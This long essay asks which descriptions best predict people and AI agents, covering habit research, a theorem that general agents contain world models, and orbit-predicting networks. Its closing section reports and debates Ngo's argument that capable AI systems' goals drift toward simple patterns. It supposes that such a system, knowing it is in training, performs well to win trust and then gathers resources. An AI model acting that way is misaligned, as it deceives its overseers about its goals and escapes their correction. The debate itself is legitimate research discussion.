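People use talk of goals and beliefs to shape each other's behaviour as well as to predict it, and the two uses depend on each other. A manager who wants an employee to care more about punctuality needs some idea of what she cares about now and how she will respond to a reprimand. Shaping also makes prediction easier. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* explains Zawidzki's view that people's minds would otherwise differ in indefinitely many ways, and that mindshaping makes them similar enough for mindreading, or working out what others think and want, to be computationally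 manageable. So even if people first used goals and beliefs to regulate behaviour, descriptions in those terms could now predict it well, because people have spent their lives learning to fit them.

However, the reply weakens the 2021 claim, because a social role is largely a set of norms about what to do, and a simple policy also makes it easy to predict people who fit their roles closely. The advantage of goals has to come from cases that the role doesn't cover. No norm of office life specifies what to do about a locked station gate, but Ruth's colleagues know that she has learned to prefer being at work, as they have, and can use that to predict what she will do.

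Zawidzki's arguments also leave more room for goals than the contrast with mindreading suggests. A review of his 2013 book *Mindshaping* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the book's best arguments in its treatment of cases where people seem to need sophisticated mindreading. Zawidzki explains these cases with much lighter assumptions about the rational pursuit of goals, which infants apply to boxes, hands and teddy bears as readily as to people. He is criticising the attribution of full-blown beliefs and desires. An observer who assumes that Ruth wants to get to work and knows what everyone knows about the buses can predict that she will take the number 12 bus without attributing full-blown beliefs and desires to her.

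If people's beliefs and desires are easy to guess because their communities shape them, an observer should be less confident in guessing those of an agent that no community has shaped. The observer can still assume that the agent takes efficient routes to its goals, as infants assume of a moving ball, but has less reason to expect those goals to be familiar.

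## Where habits, norms and character predict people better

The main critic in the 2021 exchange thought that everyday psychology handles duties better than utility theory does. "Do not lie" is easy to state, but the critic said that utility theory makes goals of this kind very complicated.

How briefly a utility function can describe a rule against lying depends on what the function is allowed to score. Suppose Ruth could stop two colleagues from lying to a client by telling one lie herself. If her utility function subtracts a point for every lie anyone tells, the planner will choose the lie, because one lie is better than two. Someone who follows a rule against lying will usually refuse. To predict that refusal from outcomes alone, an observer needs extra bits to describe other things Ruth cares about, such as her reputation, and more bits to explain why she would refuse even if nobody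 would find out.

A utility function that subtracts a point only when Ruth herself lies is short and predicts her refusal. But it scores her own actions, so it does little more than copy the policy "do not lie". The critic's objection therefore applies to utility functions that score only outcomes. That restriction also helps keep the goal-belief prior distinct from the policy prior, so the claim's proponent can't simply drop it.

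The proponent answered that such rules describe policies, which concedes part of the critic's point. An observer would then start with simple policies and turn to simple goals and beliefs in the many cases where simple policies work badly. The proponent still thought utility theory was worth having because it formalizes the everyday notion of a goal. The critic replied that behaviourism was also more formal than intuitive psychology, but less correct.

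When an observer predicts from a rule, the rule replaces the person's goals, but the observer still needs to know some of the person's beliefs. A rule against lying, for example, depends on beliefs because lying means saying something one believes to be false. If Ruth thinks her line will reopen on Thursday, an observer who trusts her honesty predicts that she will say Thursday, even if the operator has since changed the date.

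### Habit against intention

Habits are the more obvious case for a policy description. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, define a habit as a tendency to repeat a response in a stable setting. With practice, the setting can trigger the response with very little thought. When a behaviour is new or the setting changes, people have to decide what to do, and their intentions matter more. Triandis had already proposed in 1977, as quoted by Ji and Wood (2007), that intention alone governs untried behaviour, while habit very likely governs behaviour that someone has repeated many times.

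Ouellette and Wood give the example of a person who eats doughnuts from the office vending machine for breakfast. If the machine runs out, this person may go to a café and eat something healthier instead of trying the machine in the next building. An observer who had inferred a strong desire for doughnuts from the earlier breakfasts would have predicted the other machine, but the person ate doughnuts just because they were easy to get. So habitual behaviour can mislead someone who uses it to infer goals.

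Ouellette and Wood combined 64 studies that used people's past behaviour to predict their intentions or their later behaviour. In a typical study, researchers asked young adults how often they had recently done something and whether they intended to do it, then measured what they did a week or two later. The correlation between past and later behaviour was 0.59 for things people can do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, attending class or drinking milk. It was 0.27 for things that come up once or twice a year in changing settings, such as voting, giving blood or getting a flu vaccination.

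People tend to intend what they already do, so Ouellette and Wood also estimated weights for past behaviour and intention, each with the other held fixed. A weight of 0.45 for past behaviour means that, among people with equally strong intentions, those whose past frequency was one standard deviation higher scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on later behaviour, on average. The percentages in the table are derived from the same pooled correlations.

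| | Daily or weekly, stable setting | Once or twice a year, changing setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of past behaviour | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Weight of intention | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Variation explained by past behaviour alone | 41% | 14% |
| Variation explained by intention alone | 35% | 45% |
| Variation explained by both | 45% | 46% |

If an observer already knows how often someone wears a seat belt, knowing their intentions adds only four percentage points to the variation explained. For blood donation, by contrast, the past record adds about one point to what intentions already explain.

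These weights come from only eight results for the first group and six for the second, and the results within each group varied far more than chance would produce. Frequent behaviours also mostly had stable settings, so Ouellette and Wood merged frequency and stability into one scale, and the comparison can't show which of them matters more. An observer with the goal-belief prior also has to work out a person's plan from her goals and beliefs, whereas someone who says she will give blood on Friday has already done that planning. So the 0.62 is probably closer to an upper limit on how well such an observer would do than to a fair test of the prior.

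### What later studies changed

Past behaviour is a crude measure of habit, because people may repeat an action for the same reason they did it before, such as a lasting goal. *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) combined 267 studies that measured habit more directly, mostly with questionnaires about whether people did something automatically or as part of a routine.

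Habit had a weight of 0.26 for behaviours that people can perform often and in stable settings, and 0.18 for the rest. Its weight was also higher for simple behaviours (0.29) than for complex ones (0.18). Both differences fit the 1998 account. But intention had nearly the same weight for behaviours suited to habit (0.30) as for the others (0.31), so there was no sign that intention matters less as habit grows stronger. Hagger and colleagues suggest that sorting whole studies by type of behaviour may be too coarse to detect the change, since people in the same study differ in how strongly they have formed the habit. However, the 1998 analysis sorted studies in much the same way, and its contrast depends on far fewer results.

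When Hagger and colleagues added past behaviour to the model, it had the largest direct weight, 0.33, compared with 0.22 for intention and 0.12 for habit. Together the three predictors explained only 24 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Only about an eighth of past behaviour's total effect passed through measured habit. Predicting that people will do what they did before will therefore often be right, but mostly for reasons these questionnaires don't capture as habit. Earlier studies that Hagger and colleagues cite attribute some of the effect to personality. Lasting goals could account for more of it, in which case the goal-belief description would explain some of the success of predicting from past behaviour.

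Experiments can show what happens when people change their minds, which these correlations cannot. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So when a friend resolves to exercise more, an observer should expect some change, but less than the strength of the new resolve suggests. According to Hagger and colleagues, the same analysis found a closer link between intention and behaviour where habits were unlikely to form. That agrees with Ouellette and Wood, so the evidence on whether habit weakens this link is mixed.

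### Whether observers allow for habits

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that separates habits from goals in rats. Rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever, before letting the rats use the lever again. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. An observer who knew about the illness and predicted from goals would have been right about the first group and wrong about the second.

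Gershman and colleagues tested whether people expect this of one another. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. Then a new shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94 per cent of participants predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86 per cent still did. Real people seem to be less alert to new shortcuts than these predictions imply. In virtual maze studies that Gershman and colleagues cite, most participants who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later.

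In another version, the question said that the commuter might have formed a habit. Participants then thought he was more likely to keep to his old route the longer he had used it, but they still put the chance below one half after 20 days, and their estimates seemed to level off at about one half. When the question didn't mention habits, the number of days made no significant difference.

People allowed for habits much more readily in a story about a door knob. A man starting a new job hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted what he would do on a scale from 0, definitely anticlockwise, to 100, definitely clockwise. They answered 83 on average if the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case they leaned towards expecting the mistake he had just heard about. Another group answered 33 if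 he had the wrong habit and was rushing to a meeting, but 64 if he had plenty of time and hesitated first. Participants also expected more mistakes when he was preoccupied.

So people distinguish habitual from planned action, and in the door-knob stories they did so without prompting. It is harder to say whether they do so often enough, because the commuter and the office worker were fictional, which left no real outcomes to check the predictions against, and the maze studies used a different task. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute habits too rarely, perhaps because they are aware of their own planning but often unaware of their habits. Diary studies are consistent with this suspicion. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) reports that much of everyday action is habitual repetition.

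This weakens the everyday argument for the 2021 claim. If people notice plans more easily than habits, they will talk about plans even when habits would predict behavior better.

### Character and situation

The philosopher Kristin Andrews goes further and argues that people often predict one another from traits, stereotypes and situations without attributing any beliefs. A customer who sits down in a restaurant expects the waiter to bring a menu because that is what waiters do. The customer doesn't need to reason that the waiter wants to keep his job and believes that bringing menus is part of it. The proponent of the 2021 claim was right that people sometimes need more than habits and norms, but if most encounters are like this one, those occasions may be fairly rare.

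A trait can predict behavior in more situations than a habit can. A colleague who has only ever seen Ruth arrive at the office on time can call her punctual and predict that she will be early for the dentist. "Punctual" is a policy with a very short description that covers many situations. Ouellette and Wood cite a complaint by the psychologist Icek Ajzen that such a trait explains nothing, because being punctual just means being on time. That seems fair as a point about explanation, but a colleague deciding whether to start a meeting without Ruth only needs the prediction.

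When her line is closed, an observer can predict from Ruth's punctuality that she will reach her desk by nine, but not whether she will take the bus or a taxi. To predict which, the observer needs to know what she believes about buses and drivers. Being punctual is also hard to distinguish from wanting to be on time, so some predictions from character may be shorthand for predictions from goals. Clumsiness is different because it doesn't correspond to a goal of dropping things.

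### A model trained on ten million choices

An observer could also skip these descriptions and train a large model on what people did. Marcel Binz and his colleagues did this with Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Their dataset, Psych-101, contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* lists risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas among the subjects. The team wrote up every experiment in ordinary language and fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model on the write-ups and choices. That model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, according to heise online's *Study: AI model "Centaur" predicts human behavior*.

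Binz and his colleagues report that Centaur predicted people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists usually design for one kind of task, and that it carried over to new cover stories and to tasks with a changed structure. The second result matters more here because a changed task resembles Ruth's closed line on a smaller scale, while a new participant in a familiar experiment is still doing what thousands of others did before.

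Centaur has the form of a policy. It takes a description of the situation and the person's earlier choices and returns probabilities for the next choice, with no separate utility function or planner. But its base model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and believe, so the network may compute something like a goal before it gives an answer. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it does. A better test would keep the options the same and reverse the goal in the instructions, for example by asking participants to lose as many points as possible. If Centaur's predictions reversed as people's choices did, it would at least be using the stated goal. If it kept predicting the choices that usually win, it would resemble the tic-tac-toe table that kept giving moves for the old rules.

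Centaur is too complex to be evidence that simple policies predict people well. At 16 bits per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take about 1.1 trillion bits. Listing ten million choices between two options would take ten million bits, so the model is about 100,000 times as long as such a list. An observer who already has the base model needs only the changes made by fine-tuning, but then most of the description is in the observer's background knowledge, and nobody knows how much of that knowledge is about goals.

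Whalen notes in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that most of the data came from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and quotes Binz as saying that other researchers still need to validate the model. People in experiments also have unusually clear goals, since the instructions usually state them. Success in predicting them may not carry over to a commuter whose goals the observer has to guess.

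### Choosing a description for a person

The best evidence for predicting people from their past behaviour is for actions they have done many times in a setting that hasn't changed. In those cases, it is hard to find a better predictor. The advantage shrinks for complicated actions, which leave more to decide each time. Because the studies mostly combined frequency with stability, they provide little evidence about well-practised actions in a changed setting, such as commuting on a day when the train line is closed.

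Attention and time to think also matter. Gershman and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to keep other things in mind chose as if from habit, and some evidence that time pressure has a similar effect. The 2021 claim already excludes people without time to think, which seems right.

Stakes are a less reliable guide to whether people will plan or follow habits. Ouellette and Wood caution that habits also form around important and lasting parts of people's lives. Fastening a seat belt can save a life, and most drivers do it without thinking. High stakes make goals the better basis for prediction mainly when they lead someone to stop and reconsider. Even then, a person who treats honesty as a duty may stay honest despite considerable harm to their own interests.

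Applied to Ruth, these conditions give different answers on different mornings.

| Morning | Description to try first | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Tuesday | Habit | She takes her usual train |
| The line is closed, and she planned her journey the evening before | Goals and beliefs | She leaves early for the number 12 bus |
| The line is closed, but she oversleeps and rushes out | Habit, with less confidence | She starts walking to the station |
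| She is late because she overslept, and could blame the trains | Norm | She admits that she overslept |

The third morning is the hardest to predict. Ruth knows about the closure and had a whole evening to think about it, so she meets the conditions of the 2021 claim, and an observer who predicts from her goals will expect her at the bus stop. But she has to remember the previous night's plan while hurrying out of the door, and she may be halfway to the station before she does.

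## Whether capable agents need a world-model, and a simple one

The prediction that Ruth will be at the bus stop assumes she knows that the number 12 runs to the centre. That is a safe assumption about a commuter, but with an unfamiliar agent, such as a trained network, the observer needs a reason to think it has a model of its surroundings at all, and a way to guess what the model contains.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and acting without any internal representation. A theorem from 2025 limits how much intelligent behaviour is possible without one.

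### What the theorem assumes

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. The model consists of transition probabilities, which give the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The proof makes these assumptions:

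- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment and never chooses at random.
- The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
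- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

The last assumption concerns competence only. The agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot works in a building where a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An observer doesn't know this figure and never watches the robot push the door. The observer asks the robot to show either a green or a red light, and then push the door ten times. The robot meets its goal if it showed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it showed red and the door opens more than k times.

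The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative. The colour of the light reveals its choice.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Red |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Red |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Green |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Green |

The observer repeats the question with different values of k and finds that the robot switches to green at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is rough, because a robot whose door opened on 68 or 72 per cent of pushes would switch at the same point.

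A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose any alternative at least half as likely as the better one. At k = 6 and k = 7, both lights meet this standard, so the robot could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

With N pushes, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. The goal has depth 2N + 1, because each push adds two sub-goals (pushing the door and getting the required result) and the light adds one. For the stiff door, the largest possible errors are as follows.

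| Pushes | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore contain an accurate model if it keeps up that rate on very long goals. An agent with a short horizon, however, doesn't need to know about rare events. If a door jams on one push in a hundred, the best bet for ten pushes is that it won't jam at all, so the observer's estimate of the jam rate is zero.

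An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model in this sense. It has to know which action is most likely to produce each result, but not how likely the result is. The paper proves that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices can't be used to infer limits on any single transition probability, because the same choices would also be perfect in an environment where every action had the same effect.

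*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because in the door example a robot that tosses a coin to pick its light and then makes the ten pushes succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the door.

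Richens and his colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents had explicit models and planned with them. The experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from behaviour, but it did not test whether agents built without a model develop one.

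### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to any policy, including one written as a gigantic table with an entry for every goal and history. Such a table would contain the transition probabilities in the sense that an observer could work them out from its entries, but it wouldn't store them separately or use them to plan. The tic-tac-toe table that failed when the rules changed doesn't contradict the theorem, because it covered only one goal.

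The theorem applies to agents that pursue whatever goal they are given, so it also doesn't show that an agent has one fixed goal. An agent that pursues only one goal might need much less knowledge.

The procedure recovers how the environment works, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover beliefs, the observer must instead assume that the agent's choices would succeed nearly as often as possible if its own model were true. The observer can then use the same questions to recover that model, even if it is wrong. This version is more useful for predicting someone like Ruth, who may have missed the notice about her line.

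Ruth's case also differs from the theorem's setting because the closed line changes her environment and not her goal. The theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt covers changes to the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it as showing that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it stays close to the best possible performance across a family of interventions on its environment.

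A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever a gate is locked. A robot can plan its ordinary routes without knowing whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp controls the lock. But if somebody unscrews the bulb, the robot has to know which controls the other to predict whether the gate will stay locked.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect the model to be simple. The 20-state environment has 100 state-action pairs, each with up to five possible outcomes, so up to 400 probabilities can vary independently. Specifying all 400 to within 0.03 takes about 1,600 bits, or 4 bits each, and halving the error adds another 400. Since the probabilities were random, no short rule summarises them. In an environment like this, a more capable agent needs a longer model. A capable agent's model can be simple only if the agent's environment has patterns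 that allow a short description.

### Intelligence as compression

The main argument for expecting simple models is that intelligence consists largely of finding patterns that allow a shorter description of the data. Somebody who recognises a cat in a picture can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. Scientific laws summarise much larger collections of facts in the same way. Marcus Hutter, who formulated AIXI, is the most prominent advocate of this view and created a prize for compressing text. The success of language models, which learn by predicting text, is some evidence for this view, because a program that predicts text well can also be used to compress text.

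But better compression doesn't have to mean a shorter model. As with the mazes, adding 1,000 bits to the model shortens the total description if it saves a hundredth of a bit on each of more than 100,000 observations. The best compression of a lot of experience may therefore use a long model. A capable agent's model may also be longer because it covers things that a simpler agent doesn't represent. People understand many things more compactly than mice do, but they also understand things that mice don't, such as calculus.

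Deriving facts from simple laws can also be too slow. Most of chemistry follows in principle from the basic laws of physics, but working it out that way takes far too long to be useful in a laboratory. People and language models therefore store many facts that they could in theory derive. Even a much more intelligent agent would save time by doing the same.

A park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the park's animals might then learn the theory of evolution. The ranger could now forget some of those facts and derive them again when necessary, but remembering them is more practical, so the theory adds to what the ranger has to store. It helps by organising the facts. The ranger can group many observations under ideas such as kin altruism (helping relatives at a cost to oneself) and make better guesses about a species that has just moved into the park.

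On this view, intelligence makes an agent's knowledge more systematic, though not necessarily smaller. Knowledge is systematic to the extent that its representations form a hierarchy in which the lower ones could be derived again from simple ones at the top. Nobody has proved this claim about intelligence, which rests on intuition and analogies, such as a comparison with well-run organisations. Whether similar pressures simplify goals is a separate question.

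The distinction between size and systematicity matters less to an observer than it seems. Description length ignores running time, so facts that follow from the ranger's theory add very little to the shortest description of what the ranger knows. These facts matter when the ranger has stored one and it goes out of date. Suppose the wolves leave a valley where the deer have always stayed among the trees. A ranger with time to think will expect the deer to start grazing in the open, while one in a hurry may go straight to the trees. The observer needs to know whether the ranger will use the theory or the stored fact.

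### Networks that predict orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether accurate prediction leads a learner to a compact theory, because the theory is known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens (units of data) drawn from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

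To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and his colleagues trained it further on a new quantity, the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for orbits in our solar system and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses, distances and velocities should learn this force easily, because it is a simple function of them, but the network's predictions were poor.

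They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. Three of the five formulas left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search found the correct law every time.

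Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The network had kept the information its task required and lost much of the rest.

These results are compatible with the world-model theorem. Networks that only predict sequences don't pursue goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Also, a world-model in the theorem's sense is just something that predicts the next state, and the orbit network did that very well. But it lacked a compact law that it could apply to a new question.

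In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and his colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

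Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. They then used linear probes, which test how accurately a weighted sum of a network's internal activity can reproduce some quantity. The results depended on how many past positions the network received.

| Past positions visible | Variation explained, forces | Variation explained, shape of the ellipse |
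|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

Networks given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while those given only two positions represented forces, as Newton did. The networks with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description here, even though Newton's applies more widely.

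The two descriptions would lead to different predictions if something knocked a planet onto a new orbit. A network that used only the last two positions should predict the new path almost at once, while one that fitted an ellipse to the last hundred would keep including positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can handle situations very unlike the training data. Their probes show only that the network contains information about forces. The earlier test is more relevant to an observer because it examined what a network did with a new problem.

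### Which world-model to attribute

An observer could assume that a capable agent has the true model of its surroundings, the simplest model that fits its experience, or a patchwork of models that each work for some purposes. A patchwork is the best general assumption, but some parts of it are more reliable than others. The theorem gives good reason to expect an agent's model to be close to the truth where the agent has reached many different goals that take many steps. If an agent has performed only one narrow task, the orbit and Othello networks suggest that its model may contain little more than the task required.

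The observer can describe the agent's beliefs fairly briefly as the truth plus a list of exceptions. For Ruth, the only exception that matters might be that she hasn't heard about the closure. Simplicity is most useful where neither competence nor experience shows what the agent believes. Even there, it is only a reason to prefer one guess to another, since Bellot and colleagues' bounds show that many different beliefs about new conditions can fit the same past behaviour.

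AI agents built around language models may have a more literal patchwork. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that their knowledge of the world is usually spread across the network's weights, its prompts, databases, tools and the code that controls them, which makes it hard to inspect and update. If such an agent were planning Ruth's journey, its prompt might include the notice about the closed line while its timetable database still listed the 7.42 train. To predict its suggested route, an observer would have to know which of the two it consults last.

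Attributing true beliefs to an agent also becomes harder when the agent knows more than the observer. An observer without a bus map can believe that Ruth knows the buses and still not know which one she will take. In principle, the observer could ask a cooperative agent the either-or questions from the proof and build the missing map from its answers. So far, the published test of that procedure covers an environment with 20 states.

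## Whether capable agents come to have simple goals

We can learn less about a capable agent's goals from its successes than about its beliefs, because an agent can pursue a strange goal as competently as an ordinary one. The goal-belief prior will therefore work for highly capable agents only if they tend to have simple goals. This makes it important to know whether becoming more capable makes an agent's goals simpler.

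### The argument from compression

In 2024 Richard Ngo set out an argument that it does. He was restating ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and said that he didn't necessarily endorse the result. The argument has three premises:

- More intelligent agents compress their representations of the world more.
- The simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope. An agent with a decomposable goal can value each part of the world separately and add up the results.
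- The pressure to compress acts on goals as well as beliefs, and it doesn't let up. The goals of increasingly intelligent AI systems therefore drift towards maximising some simple pattern, such as the number of molecules with a certain shape.

The first premise is the view of intelligence as compression, which Ngo later weakened to the claim that intelligence makes knowledge more systematic.

Twenty lamps can be on or off in 2^20 combinations, so an arbitrary goal about them needs a table of 1,048,576 values. If each lamp has its own value and the agent adds the values up, 20 numbers are enough. If all the lamps count equally, the goal is just to light as many as possible. Limiting the goal to one room makes it more modest, but it then takes longer to describe because the description must specify what counts as a room. Ngo thinks a boundary in scientific terms, such as everything the agent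 could ever affect, would be easier to specify. He first used goals with no limit, until a reader pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate some of the conditions for rational choice.

Training may not prevent the drift in the third premise. A system that neglected its tasks to make molecules would earn less reward, but a system that understands it is in training might do its tasks well to gain people's trust, and nearly any broad goal would give it a reason to do so. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its goal, so the goal could keep getting simpler without changing the behaviour.

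An observer who accepted the whole argument would know the form of such an agent's goal but almost nothing about its content. If a pattern takes 40 bits to describe, about a trillion goals are equally simple. The observer could expect the agent to gather materials and energy, which help with any of these goals, but couldn't guess what it would build. The agent's good record in training wouldn't reveal its goal, because an agent with any of these goals would have produced the same record.

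### Utilitarianism as a model

In an earlier essay, *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a mechanism for the drift, in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did the same with beliefs when they began to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Most people value honesty, kindness, dignity and much else separately. Utilitarians start from similar intuitions and come to see these things as ways of increasing welfare, which becomes the main thing they value for its own sake. This usually has little effect on what they do, but it matters in unusual cases, such as Ruth's chance to prevent two lies by telling one. A utilitarian in her place would lie if that left people better off.

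Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo reads their positions as different compromises between simplicity and keeping one's original values. Some list the goods that make a life go well, which preserves many of those values but takes many words to state. Others count the satisfaction of preferences, which is shorter to state but gives weight to preferences that seem pointless. Those who count only pleasure have the shortest theory. The most extreme of them would fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which is close to maximising a simple pattern.

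The essay calls the opposing force conservatism, an agent's tendency to preserve its existing values and goals. Few people feel a need to systematise their taste in food, and Ngo suspects that AI systems will systematise less than people do. Large networks could be bigger than human brains and learn from more data, so people may depend more on simple ideas to reach the same level of skill.

Training can also make a value narrower. Suppose a system has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. In those settings, "acquire money" earns as much reward as "acquire resources", so the broader value may disappear if the narrower one is simpler to represent. Systematising and narrowing can both shorten a goal, but they lead to opposite predictions about whether the system will pursue another resource when one becomes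 available.

Even an agent that strongly preferred simple goals might not adopt a goal about molecules. Ngo argues that a value is simple if it is easy to state in the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world, and a superintelligent system would have concepts at many levels, including minds and societies. "Maximise power" could then be about as simple as a goal about molecules, and "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more complex.

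### A shorter description of the same goal

One critic of the 2024 argument thought it confuses a goal with its description. Suppose an agent has to pick a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Listing which numbers are acceptable takes ten bits, one for each number. If the agent then learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal in a single word, but the goal still covers the same five numbers. In the critic's view, a more intelligent agent compresses its descriptions of everything, including its goals, without the goals themselves becoming simpler.

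Suppose somebody then offers the program the numbers from 11 to 20. It will take 12 if its goal is now to get an even number, but if "even" was only shorthand for the original five, its goal doesn't cover 12. So the critic is right that a new description needn't change the goal, but whether the goal has changed affects what the program does in new situations, which are the ones an observer wants to predict.

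Ngo replied with the example of someone who thinks the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once this person learns that the earth is round, the old goal becomes very complicated to describe, because it now refers to an imaginary world with different physics and a conspiracy to fake the photographs from space. The natural response is to adopt a nearby goal that is simple in the new concepts, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. Ngo thinks something similar happens, less dramatically, when a concept merely turns out to be messy. Describing a goal about air requires deciding what to do with mixtures whose proportions of nitrogen and oxygen are slightly wrong, so an agent might replace it with a goal about gases.

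The critic accepted that different goals can turn into the same new one, but expected the overall change to be small. Better concepts also let an agent draw finer distinctions, which make new complicated goals possible as well as simple ones.

The flat-earther's case shows that agents sometimes have to revise a goal when they revise their beliefs. It gives less support to a steady drift toward simpler goals, because most goals don't depend on concepts that turn out to be mistaken. Ruth can learn a lot of chemistry and physics and still want to be at work by nine. And where a goal does have to change, simplicity may not determine which goal replaces it. An observer who knows that the explorer has just learned that the earth has no edge still can't tell whether they will now try to reach space or the South Pole.

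### Why goals might multiply

Another critic pointed out that more intelligent animals seem to want more things. A dog's goals are more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's are more complex still. Each goal may take fewer bits to encode in a more capable mind, but it can also want things that a simpler mind can't represent, such as a proof of a particular theorem.

Ngo answered that his argument doesn't require a single goal, since an AI system with many goals would be just as dangerous if one of them was to fill the universe with a pattern. That may be enough to justify a warning, but to predict the agent, an observer needs bits to specify each goal and more bits to specify how the agent weighs the goals against one another.

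Evolution produced complicated goals from a simple pressure. Natural selection favoured mammals by one criterion, the survival and reproduction of their genes, yet mammals came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a 2023 essay, argues that neither people nor other animals behave as if they had a single fixed utility function. One reply was that agents with such a mixture of values might still build a machine that maximises one fixed function. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the builders' own goals to become simpler.

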